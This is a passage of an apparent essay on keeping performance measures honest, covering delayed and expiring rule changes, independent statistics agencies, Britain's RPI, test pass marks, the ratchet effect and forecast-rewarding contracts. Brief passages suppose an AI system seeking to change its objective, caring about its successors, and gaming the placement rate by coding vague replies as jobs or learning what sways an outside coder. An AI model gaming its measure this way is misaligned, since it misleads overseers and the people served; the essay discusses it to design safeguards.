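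These conditions are weaker than they look. The minister judges whether a development is significant, and the same wording would allow a lower target if enough other countries abandoned theirs. The conditions also don't bind Parliament, which can repeal the whole Act by an ordinary majority. The Conservative Party promised in October 2025 to repeal it. A list of conditions stops a minister from quietly changing the objective by order, but it doesn't stop a government that is willing to argue publicly for the change.

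A good condition for reopening the employment service's definition is an event that the service cannot cause and that somebody else records. Examples are a change in the law on who may register and a three-point rise in national unemployment. A rule that reopened the definition whenever 15% of clients had medical certificates would be a mistake, because the service could reach 15% by encouraging clients to get them.

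### A delay before the change takes effect

People have less reason to seek an easy target if they will have left before it applies. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule discusses rules that reduce self-interest by making decision-makers unsure whether they will gain or lose from their decision. Delay can do this because the interests of those who made a rule may have faded by the time it applies. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next House election. Similarly, Britain announced in 2020 that it would change the formula for its retail price index, but not before 2030.

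Suppose the director of the employment service has two years left in office when the legislature votes on the narrower definition of "job-ready", which adds 7.4 points a year to the placement rate. The table compares the total points the director gains in those two years with the total for a service that looks ten years ahead.

| When the definition applies | Gain to a director with two years left | Gain to a service looking ten years ahead |
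|---|---|---|
| At once | 14.8 | 74.0 |
| After one year | 7.4 | 66.6 |
| After two years | 0 | 59.2 |
| After five years | 0 | 37.0 |

Because campaigning loses 2 points in placements, a one-year delay doubles the chance of success the director needs for the campaign to be worthwhile, from 13.5% to 27%. With a two-year delay, the campaign is never worthwhile.

Delay also makes a director less likely to block a good reform. Measuring year-long jobs would lower the service's score from 52 to 47. The director would lose 10 points if the change applied at once and none if it applied after two years. But the delay also removes any credit the director might have earned for proposing the reform.

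A delay does much less to deter a permanent institution from changing its principles. The two-year delay that removes the director's whole gain removes only a fifth of the service's ten-year gain, and the service would still find a campaign worthwhile with a 4% chance of success. Members of Congress are in a similar position, since most who seek re-election win and then collect the higher pay. Deterring the service would take a ten-year delay, which would also hold up every useful change.

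An AI system has no retirement date, so the effect of delay depends on how far ahead it plans. If it considers only this year's score, a one-year delay removes the whole gain from changing the objective, but if managers tell it to maximize the placement rate over ten years, it has the same reason as the service to seek the change. Replacing the software every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because the new version would probably get the same instructions. A system might also care what happens to its successors, as GLM-5.3 occasionally seemed to when reasoning about later models.

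Delay also gives other people time to object, however patient the optimizer is. During the waiting period, the service can publish its results under both definitions, so clients and journalists see 52% next to 59.4% before the higher figure becomes official. If the delay runs past an election, a new legislature can cancel the change. The service should also apply a new definition only to clients who register after it takes effect. Because the service counts placements after six months, nobody could then use a change in the fifth month to improve that year's results.

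### Emergency changes that expire

Delay is dangerous when circumstances change suddenly. If a pandemic stops employers from hiring and the placement rate falls to 40%, a 60% target gives staff no useful information, and they may drop the hardest clients or invent placements to meet it.

A temporary target risks becoming permanent. In March 2020, the European Union let its members exceed its usual limits on government borrowing because of the pandemic. The exemption lasted until the end of 2023, by which time its main justification was the war in Ukraine. Each extension may have been reasonable, but because the exemption had no set end date, nobody had to win a vote to keep it.

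South Africa's constitution puts the burden on those who want an emergency to continue. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60%.

The employment service could have a similar rule. If national vacancies fell by a third within three months, a legislative committee could lower the target to 45% for six months. The target would then return to 60% unless the full legislature voted to extend the exception, with a larger majority each time. The committee could change the target level but not the measure or the people it counts. If it could change those too, results from before, during and after the emergency would not be comparable, and managers could use a crisis to get a definition they already wanted.

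Emergency changes to software need the same treatment. If caseworkers are overwhelmed, technical staff may have to raise the threshold for intensive help from 50% to 75% that same day. The software should restore the old value automatically on a date that neither the staff nor the AI system can edit. If someone has to remember to change it back, 2,700 clients may still be without intensive help long after the emergency ends.

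## Keeping the measurement away from those it judges

Rules about timing only work on changes that somebody declares. Whoever collects the figures can change what an institution has to achieve without changing the target or the written definition. Suppose the employment service messages its 10,000 clients after six months to find out who is in work, and 5,200 of them have jobs. If it sends reminders only to the clients most likely to have jobs, it might get replies from 70% of those in work and 50% of those out of work. It would then hear from 3,640 people with jobs and 2,400 without, and could report a placement rate of 60.3% instead of 52%, even though every reply was true.

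The *measurement body* is whoever defines, collects and publishes the measure. At the employment service this is the statistics unit, which works for the managers whose performance is judged using its figures. Governments have had the same problem for much longer with inflation, unemployment and public debt, and many have given the people who produce those figures some independence from the ministers who have to answer for them.

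### How statistical agencies protect their figures

The general standard is the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which its Statistical Commission adopted in 1994. *BT Pension Scheme Trustees Limited & Ors v UK Statistics Authority* (2022), an English High Court judgment about a price index, quotes three of them. Agencies must publish impartially, because citizens are entitled to the information. They must also choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations" and explain their sources and methods. The principles have no means of enforcement, so each country needs its own rules.

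One common rule is to give the head of a statistical agency a fixed term, so that keeping the job does not depend on pleasing the government from month to month. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) serves four years and needs the Senate's approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Agency* (2026). Another is to leave methods to career staff, who keep their posts when governments change. In Britain, the UK Statistics Authority answers to Parliament, not to a minister. If its board rejects the chief statistician's advice on a method, it must publish its reasons. The people who produce a statistic also have no part in deciding whether it meets the official code of practice.

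Release calendars stop a government from holding back bad news until after an election. Britain's Office for National Statistics published October's inflation figures on 18 November 2026 and gave 16 December as the date of the next release (*Consumer price inflation, UK*, 2026). Agencies also limit who sees the figures early, since a minister with a day's notice can prepare an excuse or tip off a friend. American presidents usually get the jobs figures the day before they are published. In June 2018, about an hour before a strong report came out, Donald Trump posted that he was looking forward to the figures, and bond prices moved at once.

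Agencies also announce changes of method before anybody knows whether the next figure will rise or fall. They publish their revisions so that outsiders can compare the first estimate with the later one.

### Argentina's missing inflation

Argentina's inflation passed 12% in 2006. In January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and dismissed the people who calculated the consumer price index. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) reports that the government had earlier tried to find out which shops INDEC sampled. A government that knows the sample can lower measured inflation by pressuring only those shops.

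Private economists soon published much higher estimates, which the government dismissed because their samples were small. Alberto Cavallo, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoided this objection by using software to record every price on supermarket websites each day. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013), he averaged the price changes within each category of goods, then combined the categories using the official index's own weights. Between October 2007 and March 2011, his index for Argentina rose by an average of 20.14% a year, compared with 8.38% in the official figures for the same kinds of goods.

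A gap like this could mean that online prices are a poor guide to inflation, so Cavallo tried the method in four other countries. He found annual inflation of 3.00% in Chile, against an official 3.19%, and 27.43% in Venezuela, against 29.38%. The online and official rates also matched closely on average in Brazil and Colombia. He then checked whether something peculiar to Argentina explained the gap. A second supermarket with richer customers gave a similar result, and so did an index made up only of goods under price controls. He also rebuilt the official basket of basic foods from its published definition. The price of his basket had risen by 91%, compared with 31% in the official figures.

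The official series still rose and fell at about the right times, and Cavallo could reproduce it quite well by taking one third of the inflation he observed. He infers that officials were probably altering the totals at the end of the process, which only a handful of people saw, and leaving the thousands of individual prices alone. This is a guess, but it fits the data better than anything else he tried.

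The false figures spread into other statistics. Using Cavallo's food prices puts 6.69% of Argentines in extreme poverty, compared with 2.5% officially. The government reported higher inflation in the GDP deflator, which few people besides economists follow, than in the consumer index. The deflator is used to calculate real growth, and using the consumer index instead would have made that growth look implausibly fast.

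In February 2011 the government sent economists letters imposing large fines and threatening prison if they kept publishing their own estimates. Most gave in. Cavallo collected his data remotely, so the government could not interfere with it. He dates the deception to 2007–2015. The website he founded, Inflacion Verdadera, stopped publishing an Argentine index in 2018.

### Greece's deficit and the statistician who reported it

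European Union rules limit a government's yearly deficit to 3% of national output. In spring 2009, Greece expected a deficit of 3.7% for that year. A new government raised the estimate to 12.5% in October, and the European statistics office, Eurostat, published a figure of 13.6% the following April. In a January 2010 report, the European Commission blamed both weak methods and deliberate misreporting.

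Andreas Georgiou left the International Monetary Fund to run Greece's new statistical agency in August 2010. That November he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, partly because he counted several loss-making public companies as part of the government. Eurostat accepted the figure without the reservations it had attached to many earlier ones.

Greek prosecutors accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit and so helping to justify harsher spending cuts. Courts cleared him more than once before the charge ended in 2019. But in 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of his agency's board. He argued that the European code of practice gives the head of a statistical agency sole responsibility for such decisions. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair trial, because the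 country's highest court had not explained why it refused to refer his argument to the EU's own court.

A board can sensibly vote on a method before anybody knows what figure it will produce. If it votes on the figure itself, members can vote for the one they want. Georgiou's prosecution went on for years after he left the post in 2015, and a fixed term could not have prevented that. A statistician in his position also needs legal protection for professional decisions made in good faith.

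### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 the BLS reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said the report included "rigged" numbers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. She was about a year and a half into her four-year term.

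No evidence has emerged that anybody manipulated the data. Mutikani (2026), reporting for Reuters, points out that the BLS later reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation, which a government would be unlikely to invent. Large revisions happen because many employers answer the survey late, so the first estimate relies on incomplete returns. The BLS revised its estimate when it got new information, as a statistical agency should, and the president treated the correction as proof of fraud.

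Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Antoni had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report while the BLS reassessed its methods, and the White House withdrew his nomination in September (Axios' *Trump taps BLS economist to lead the data agency*, 2026). Trump then nominated Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015. Matsumoto said no when asked at his hearing whether he had ever believed that the agency faked its data, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics* (2026).

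The Senate confirmed him on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote on dozens of nominees. Hours earlier, the BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing.

In *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto* (2026), Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the BLS would announce it in advance along with the research behind it. He also told senators that he would be the agency's only political appointee. His promise is useful, but it binds only him, and a president who can dismiss a commissioner over a statistic can also dismiss him for keeping it.

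The promise also depends on career staff who can safely say no. According to Mutikani, more than a third of senior posts at the BLS were vacant at the start of 2026. Experts warn that replacing the lost expertise will take time (Heckman, *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, 2026). In June 2026 the administration moved to strip most civil service protections from about 8,000 federal posts that it regards as policy-related (Wagner, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, 2026). Erica Groshen, who ran the BLS from 2013 to 2017, fears that the government will remove these protections from statisticians too.

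A government can also make a measure worse, without ordering anyone to change it, by not funding it adequately. Short of resources, the BLS reduced its sample of consumer prices in 2025 and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown then left the country with no unemployment rate for October.

### Britain's retail price index

Britain's retail price index (RPI) had a fault in its arithmetic, though nobody had falsified it. By the time statisticians acknowledged the fault, the government had sold bonds whose interest followed the RPI, and employers had promised pensions that rose with it. Rail fares and student loan interest also depended on it. The long effort to correct the RPI is a good test case for how to amend a measure that existing contracts depend on.

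The fault is in how the RPI averages price changes for a single item. Suppose one shop raises the price of a shirt from £10 to £20 over a year, while another cuts its price from £20 to £10. The prices have changed by factors of 2 and 0.5. The *Carli* formula, which the RPI uses, takes their ordinary average:

(2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25.

If one shop doubles the price of a shirt and another halves it, an index that averages the two factors, (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, records a 25% rise. If both shops return to their old prices the following year, it records another 25% rise. After two years the index is 56% higher, though each shirt costs what it did at the start. The *Jevons* formula multiplies the factors and takes the square root, √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so it records no change.

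Carli can never give a lower figure than Jevons for the same prices. According to the High Court, the difference in formulas raised the RPI relative to the Consumer Prices Index by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2018. In 2010 a routine improvement in how officials collected clothing prices increased the effect from about 0.5 points to about 0.9. By 2012, Britain was the only one of 28 European countries still using Carli in a national price index.

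Until 2008, the Chancellor controlled the scope and definition of the RPI while also paying interest on bonds linked to it. No other country gave a minister that much control over a central price index. Section 21 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* replaced this arrangement with a procedure:

1. The UK Statistics Authority must publish the RPI every month and is responsible for its methods.
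2. Before changing the index's coverage or basic calculation, the Authority must ask the Bank of England whether the change is fundamental and would do material harm to holders of certain older government bonds.
3. If the Bank decides that it would, the Authority needs the Chancellor's consent.

These bonds let their holders demand early repayment after such a change, which could cost the Treasury a great deal at short notice. The last of them matures in 2030, after which the Chancellor has no veto.

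### From a known fault to a correction in 2030

In January 2013 the chief statistician announced that the RPI's formula did not meet international standards but left it in place, because people with long contracts valued continuity. The Authority withdrew the RPI's official seal of quality and urged people to use something else. Six years later the RPI was still in wide use, and a House of Lords committee complained that bondholders were receiving about £1 billion a year more than they should, while commuters and students paid too much. It also accused the government of "index shopping". The government had, for instance, switched benefits and public pensions to the lower Consumer Prices Index in 2011.

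In February 2019 the Authority decided to ask for a law ending the RPI. In the meantime, it wanted to calculate the RPI using the methods and data of CPIH, a version of the Consumer Prices Index that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs. The Bank judged that the change was fundamental and would harm the bondholders. The Chancellor declined to propose a law and, after a consultation, refused consent to any change before 2030. The Authority then announced that it would make the change in February 2030, when it would no longer need his consent.

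The change will lower annual RPI inflation by about one percentage point in the long run. The gap between RPI and CPIH inflation varies, and in February 2026 the rates were 3.6% and 3.2%, according to Crossland Solicitors' *February 2026 inflation data* (2026). A pension of £10,000 that grows by 3% a year reaches about £18,100 after 20 years, but at 2% it reaches only about £14,900.

Estimates put before the court suggest that holders of bonds maturing after 2030 will lose £90–100 billion. About 10.5 million people have private pensions that promise a set income, and most belong to schemes linked to the RPI. Members of those schemes stand to lose 4–9% of their lifetime benefits, with women losing more than men on average because they live longer. The BT scheme expected to pay out £2.8 billion less in today's money, but its investments lost £3.7 billion. The winners include anyone whose fares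 or loan interest follow the RPI, and the government, which will pay less on its debt.

Five large pension funds challenged the decision in court and lost on every ground. They argued that the Authority was replacing the RPI with another index under the old name. Mr Justice Holgate held that the Act allowed fundamental changes and listed no feature of the index that had to be kept. The funds also argued that the Authority should have considered the effect on pensioners. Holgate held that the Authority was right to consider only statistical matters, since weighing winners against losers would "distort, if not undermine" its independence. Their complaint about the lack of consultation failed because the effects were too widespread to create a duty to consult, and because they had brought it too late. Holgate refused permission to appeal, and the trustees took the case no further (BT Pension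 Scheme's *RPI Judicial Review update*, 2022).

### What the index teaches about amendment

Section 21's strengths are that an expert body decides what the change should be, the minister can block it only on a narrow ground, and the veto expires. But it also delayed the change. At the committee's figure of £1 billion a year, the 11 years between the decision and its effect are worth about £11 billion to bondholders, largely at taxpayers' expense. The delay gave pension funds time to adjust, though they had known about the fault since 2012.

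A subtler flaw is that the procedure lets the Chancellor block changes that hurt bondholders but not changes that help them. The chief statistician warned that this asymmetry creates bias. Over many revisions, the measure drifts upward because changes that raise it pass more easily than changes that lower it. An employment service's placement rate would drift the same way if its managers could veto any new method that lowered it. The legislature should either give managers no veto or apply the same test to changes in both directions.

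Contracts that rely on an index need attention as well. Later government bonds provided for a replacement if the RPI "ceases to be published". That did not help the pension funds, because an amended index is still published. In an earlier case that Gordon summarises for the law firm Gowling WLG, BT's pension rules allowed a switch if the RPI became "inappropriate" but didn't state who would judge that. The court held that the company could not decide it alone.

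Suppose the employment service pays its software supplier £10,000 for every percentage point the placement rate is above 50%. Moving to the narrower definition of "job-ready" would raise the rate from 52% to 59.4% and the bonus from £20,000 to £94,000, with no extra work. The contract should require the two sides to recalculate the threshold whenever the measure changes, and name an outsider to settle disputes.

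Tying payments to a measure can also make it harder to correct mistakes. Britain's statistics office customarily does not revise RPI figures after publishing them, and the UK Statistics Authority's *Exemption for ONS from Principle 2 Practice 7* (2015) excuses it from the usual duty to correct errors. If the supplier's bonus depends on a first estimate, the service should settle the bonus later, using the revised estimate. Otherwise, the service will face pressure never to revise.

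### When the optimizer also produces the data

Argentina's government had to dismiss people to gain control of its price index, but an AI-assisted agency may give up control of its measure without noticing, because the system that optimizes the measure often also produces the data behind it. At the employment service, the software might write the interview notes, decide who gets a reminder, read the replies and code each person as "in work" or "not in work".

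Each of these steps leaves room for interpretation. A client may write that she is doing a few shifts at her cousin's café. If 300 of the 10,000 replies are this vague, coding them all as "in work" could raise the placement rate by up to three percentage points. An auditor would find this much harder to prove than invented placements, since each entry is defensible. A system trained to raise the rate may learn to code vague replies this way without anyone asking it to.

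Hiring a separate body to code the replies solves the problem only if that body does not use the same software, which would probably misread the same sentences. Even if the body uses a different model, the service's software could learn which phrases in a case note lead to the code "in work", especially if it can submit notes and see the results. The body should therefore work from the clients' own words, deny the service access to its coding model, and have people recode a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

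### An outside survey for the employment service

The safest approach is for the measurement body to survey clients itself. It could draw 1,000 names at random from a list that records everyone on the day they register, so that a later memo about who is "job-ready" would remove nobody from the sample. The service should not know who was sampled, because it could then give those clients the best caseworkers. A statistics office keeps its sample of shops secret for the same reason.

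If all 1,000 reply and the true rate is 52%, the estimate will be within about three points of it 19 times out of 20. That is precise enough to tell 52% from 60%, but not to detect a one-point improvement since last year. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 4,900 replies, nearly half the clients. The legislature should not reward or punish changes smaller than the survey can detect.

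Missing replies are a more serious problem. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 people answer and 364 of them, or 52%, have jobs. If none of the other 300 has a job, the true rate in the sample is 36.4%, and if they all do, it is 66.4%. The true rate is probably far from both extremes, but the survey alone is not enough to show that. The measurement body could look up the people who did not answer in tax records. Those records arrive months late, so it would publish a provisional figure and later a revised one, both on dates announced in advance.

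Catching invented placements takes much less effort. If 800 of the 6,000 placements on the register are invented, a random sample of 20 has a 94% chance of including at least one of them.

The service would still need its own register for daily work, but the legislature should judge the service by the outside figure and publish the difference between that figure and the register's. A steady gap of a point or two may only reflect different methods, while a gap that opens suddenly needs an explanation. Running the same survey at neighbouring services, as Cavallo did with other countries, would help show how large the gap usually is.

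The measurement body needs protection too. The legislature should appoint its head for a fixed term and allow removal only for stated reasons and after a vote. It should also set the body's budget several years ahead, since cutting the survey is an easy way to weaken the body. Managers should get the results when everybody else does. All this costs money and takes clients' time, so a small agency would do better to share a measurement body with others than to set up its own.

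### The value choices that statisticians make

Independent statisticians also make value judgments, though nobody elected them. The RPI leaves out the richest 4% of households and some of the poorest pensioners, which is a choice about whose cost of living counts. The Authority's 2013 decision to keep the Carli formula favoured bondholders, and its 2019 decision to replace it favoured borrowers and passengers. Whatever the reasons, both decisions moved large sums between people. Central banks make similar choices, and the Federal Reserve's review of how it measures inflation may involve one.

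The objection is correct, but returning the figures to ministers would give the same choices to people who gain from the answer. It would be better to separate deciding what to count from counting it. Under the standard international definition, a person who does one hour of paid work in a week is employed. Suppose 400 of the employment service's 5,200 working clients work fewer than ten hours a week. The placement rate is then 52% or 48%, depending on whether those jobs count. Statisticians can calculate both, but the legislature should choose between them, as it should choose the five-year limit in the British liver score, and it should do so before seeing the year's results.

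In the British case, neither the Authority nor the Chancellor had the job of weighing what pensioners would lose, because the Authority could consider only statistical matters and the Chancellor's veto concerned only bondholders. Holgate replied that people who choose an index for a contract are responsible for that choice, and that anything further is for Parliament. This is little help to a pensioner who never chose the index. A legislature could close this gap by requiring a separate body to report who would gain and lose from a new method, and then deciding whether to compensate the losers. Neither step would require the power to stop the statisticians from publishing the corrected figure.

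## Taking the optimizer's advice without giving it an easy target

An independent survey can show that 52% of the employment service's clients have jobs, but not how many would have jobs if the service did its best. For that, the legislature has to ask the service's managers, who know which employers are hiring and which clients need only a little help. The managers also have a reason to give a low figure, since it will probably become their target. If the service could reach 58% and they convince the legislature that 54% is the limit, about 400 people will miss out on jobs.

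Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that paying people according to whether they meet a budget or target leads both bosses and subordinates to lie when setting it. The organisation then loses the honest estimates it needs to coordinate its work. But a legislature that ignored the service's advice would do no better. A 70% target, chosen without knowing what the service could achieve, would tempt staff to invent placements or give up.

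### Pass marks and country rankings

The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, made American states test pupils in reading and mathematics and penalised schools where too few were proficient. But each state wrote its own tests and decided what counted as proficient, according to the National Center for Education Statistics report *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2011). A state could therefore improve its results by teaching children more or by lowering the pass mark.

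The federal government also gives a sample of pupils in every state a common test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which can be used to compare the states' pass marks. Schneider (2007) describes the method in *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards onto the NAEP Scales*. If 70% of a state's pupils reach its pass mark, the equivalent NAEP score is the one that 70% of that state's pupils reach.

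*Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009) used this method to compare pass marks in 2005 and 2007 in states that had substantially changed their tests.

| Test | States that changed it | Pass mark fell | Pass mark rose | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reading, grade 8 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
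| Mathematics, grade 4 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Many states appear in more than one row, and the *New York Times* counted 15 that had lowered at least one pass mark. Falls outnumbered rises by 26 to 12, which suggests that states took the easier course more often, though plenty did the opposite. The method also picks up other things, since 32 of 88 comparisons showed a significant difference even among states that reported no substantial change to their tests.

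Differences in how hard states made their pass marks accounted for about 70% of the variation between states in the share of proficient pupils. In 31 states, a ten-year-old could count as proficient in reading with a score below the level NAEP calls "basic".

Congress replaced the law in 2015, but states still set their own pass marks and still change them. Wisconsin adopted new ones in 2024, and the share of pupils it counted as proficient in English rose from about 39% to 48%. Its education department said the two years' results were not comparable. Illinois did much the same in 2025, and its figures rose from 41% to about 52% in English and from 28% to about 38% in mathematics. The Illinois board argued that its old marks had been among the strictest in the country and had failed many pupils who went on to do well at university. That may well be true, but parents had to take the word of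 a board that also answers for how the schools perform.

Staff who calculated the World Bank's Doing Business index came under pressure to improve countries' scores. The index ranked about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments used a good rank to attract investors. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, hired by the Bank's board to investigate, reported that staff had altered data for several countries. A draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. At the time, the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase from its members, including China. Under pressure from senior managers, staff looked for ways to raise China's rank, such as adding Hong Kong's data to China's. They then changed how they scored some of China's laws, and the published edition ranked China 78th.

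The investigators said part of the pressure came from Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive. She denied wrongdoing, and the International Monetary Fund, which she was running by then, kept her on after its own review. The Bank ended the index. It had also been selling governments advice on how to raise their scores. An employment service's assessors should not sell advice to the agency they assess or depend on it for their budget.

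### The ratchet effect

A service also has reason to understate what it can do, because good results may bring a harder target later. Economists call the resulting loss of effort the *ratchet effect*. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) calls the use of current performance to set later targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning" and models an enterprise that weighs current rewards against future targets.

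A simple version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the service earns one bonus point for every percentage point above its target, and the legislature moves the target part of the way towards each year's result:

next target = target + λ × (result − target),

where λ, the Greek letter lambda, is the share of the gap that the legislature closes. If λ is one half, an extra percentage point this year earns one bonus point now. But it also raises next year's target by a half, the following year's by a quarter, the one after that by an eighth, and so on. These losses add up to one, so over time the extra point earns nothing. A manager who discounts the future at a yearly rate r keeps only r/(r + λ) of the bonus. At a discount rate of 10%, that is 17%.

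Workers noticed this long before economists described it. A 1931 study of American factories quotes a worker who had learned "never to work at anything like full capacity", because bosses expected more from anybody who gave more. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) cites this remark and measures the effect at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company.

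About half of a CCU salesperson's pay depended on meeting monthly goals. In some of its sales units, supervisors set these goals as they liked. Some raised them sharply after a good month, a practice called ratcheting, while others hardly did. In August 2016 the company moved everyone to one published formula, which reduced ratcheting for people with harsh supervisors and increased it for people with lenient ones. Bojilov and colleagues compared the two groups before and after the change, and estimate that reducing a supervisor's ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19%. Going from no ratcheting to a little did twice as much harm as going from an average amount to a lot.

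Ending the practice altogether would have raised sales by 34–39%. Bojilov and colleagues regard this as an upper limit, because no company can convincingly promise never to learn from past sales. Even the new formula bases each month's goal on sales in the last three months and in the same month a year before. The weights add up to one, so every extra crate sold eventually adds a crate to later goals. Under this formula, daily sales were about 12% lower when a salesperson had reached 90–100% of the month's goal than when they had reached less than 80%, and 27% lower when they had passed 120%. Some salespeople may have run out of willing customers that month, but a union document the researchers saw described the goals as a brake on sales.

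*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which the effect was substantial when workers and employers had no alternative to each other and nearly disappeared when they had to compete. A public employment service usually has no competitors, so a ratchet should work badly there. But its managers probably depend less on bonuses than CCU's sales staff, so I would not expect a loss as large as 19%.

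### A contract that rewards an honest forecast

In the early 1970s, Soviet planners tried to make factory managers reveal what they could produce. The American economist Martin Weitzman analysed their scheme in *The new Soviet incentive model* in 1976. In his description, the planners first propose a provisional target. The factory then announces its own target, higher or lower, and its bonus depends on both the announcement and the eventual result.

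Suppose the employment service's provisional target is 52%. The service earns 2 bonus points for every percentage point it announces above 52, plus 1 for every percentage point by which it beats its announcement, and loses 3 for every percentage point by which it falls short. The table gives the bonus for a service that knows it can reach 58%.

| Announced target | Bonus for the announcement | Adjustment for the result | Total |
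|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 4 | +4 | 8 |
| 56% | 8 | +2 | 10 |
| 58% | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 60% | 16 | −6 | 10 |
| 62% | 20 | −12 | 8 |

The truth pays best. Announcing a point too few gives up 2 and recovers only 1, while announcing a point too many gains 2 and costs 3. In general, if α is the reward for beating the announcement, β the reward for announcing more and γ the penalty for falling short, the contract works when

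0 < α < β < γ.

With the service's numbers, the bonus simplifies to 2 × (result − 52) minus the size of the forecasting error. The first term rewards placing people, and subtracting the error rewards honest forecasts.

Weitzman also works out what a service will announce when it is unsure of its result. It picks the target it has a (γ − β)/(γ − α) probability of meeting. When α, β and γ are 1, 2 and 3, this probability is one half, so the service announces the middle of its range. If the legislature raised the penalty, γ, to 5, the probability would be three quarters. A service that expected 58%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, would then announce about 56%. Managers who dislike risk would go lower still. A harsh penalty for missing the target therefore produces cautious targets, so a legislature that wants a frank estimate should not impose one.

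The contract has two gaps that matter for an amendment rule. It gives the service no reason to be honest about the provisional target, because lowering the target from 52 to 50 adds 4 points to the bonus whatever happens. It also doesn't protect the measure, so with the narrower definition of "job-ready", the service could truthfully announce more than 58% and collect a larger bonus without placing any more people.

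### How the ratchet breaks the contract

Weitzman acknowledged that his analysis covered only one period and that a factory might still hold back to avoid a harder target later. A three-year example shows the problem. The employment service can reach 58% every year, and its provisional target starts at 52%.

| Next year's provisional target | What the service does | Bonus over three years |
|---|---|---|
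| Stays at 52% | Announces and reaches 58% each year | 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 |
| This year's announcement | Announces and reaches 58% each year | 12 + 0 + 0 = 12 |
| This year's announcement | Announces 52%, 52% and 58%, but reaches 58% each year | 6 + 6 + 12 = 24 |
| This year's result | Announces and reaches 58% each year | 12 + 0 + 0 = 12 |
| This year's result | Announces and reaches 54%, 56% and 58% | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |

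If the legislature starts from the last announcement, lying doubles the bonus. If it starts from the last result instead, the service earns the same 12 points by improving slowly, which takes much less work but produces 600 fewer placements.

The Soviet scheme was meant to avoid this by fixing all the numbers for five years. That helps in the early years, but a better result in the last year can hurt the factory. If the next five-year plan starts from that year's result, an extra percentage point earns the factory 2 points that year and loses it 2 in each of the next five. Weitzman could not tell whether planners kept to the fixed numbers, and reported signs that some factories did not understand the scheme. Grigoriadis, in economics lecture slides, attributes its failure to the ratchet effect, though slides are weak evidence about a whole economy.

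It is better to base the provisional target on the results of neighbouring services, because an extra placement then earns its full reward without raising the service's own target. IESE Insight, a business school publication, similarly reports that companies can reduce ratcheting by looking at results elsewhere as well as a unit's own past results.

### Why Britain's energy regulator gave up its menu

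Ofgem, which regulates Britain's gas and electricity networks, used a contract of this kind from 2005 to 2021. The networks are private monopolies, so Ofgem limits what they can charge over several years, based on what it thinks they need to spend. The companies know their costs better than Ofgem does and gain from exaggerating them. Ofgem's Information Quality Incentive offered them a menu of terms. A company that forecast costs close to Ofgem's estimate kept a larger share of any savings and received an extra payment.

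Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) includes the menu for electricity and gas transmission. The figures below are a company's gain or loss, in millions of pounds, if Ofgem estimates that the company needs £100 million.

| Actual spending | Forecast £100m | Forecast £110m | Forecast £120m | Forecast £130m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | +2.50 | +2.38 | +2.00 | +1.38 |
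| £110m | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| £120m | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 |
| £130m | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | −11.38 |

In every row, the company does best with an accurate forecast, as Weitzman's theory requires, but the reward for accuracy is small. A company that expects to spend £110 million and forecasts £120 million loses only £0.12 million. Ofgem gives an example of a larger error from gas distribution, where a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million lost just £0.3 million by its error.

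Companies still forecast too high, and by 2018 their forecasts exceeded their expected costs by as much as 23% in one of the groups Ofgem charted. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) points out that they would have earned more by forecasting accurately. The companies replied that special factors explained the gap, and most wanted to keep the menu, with stronger rewards and earlier publication. Some of the gap may also have been real savings, which the scheme was meant to encourage.

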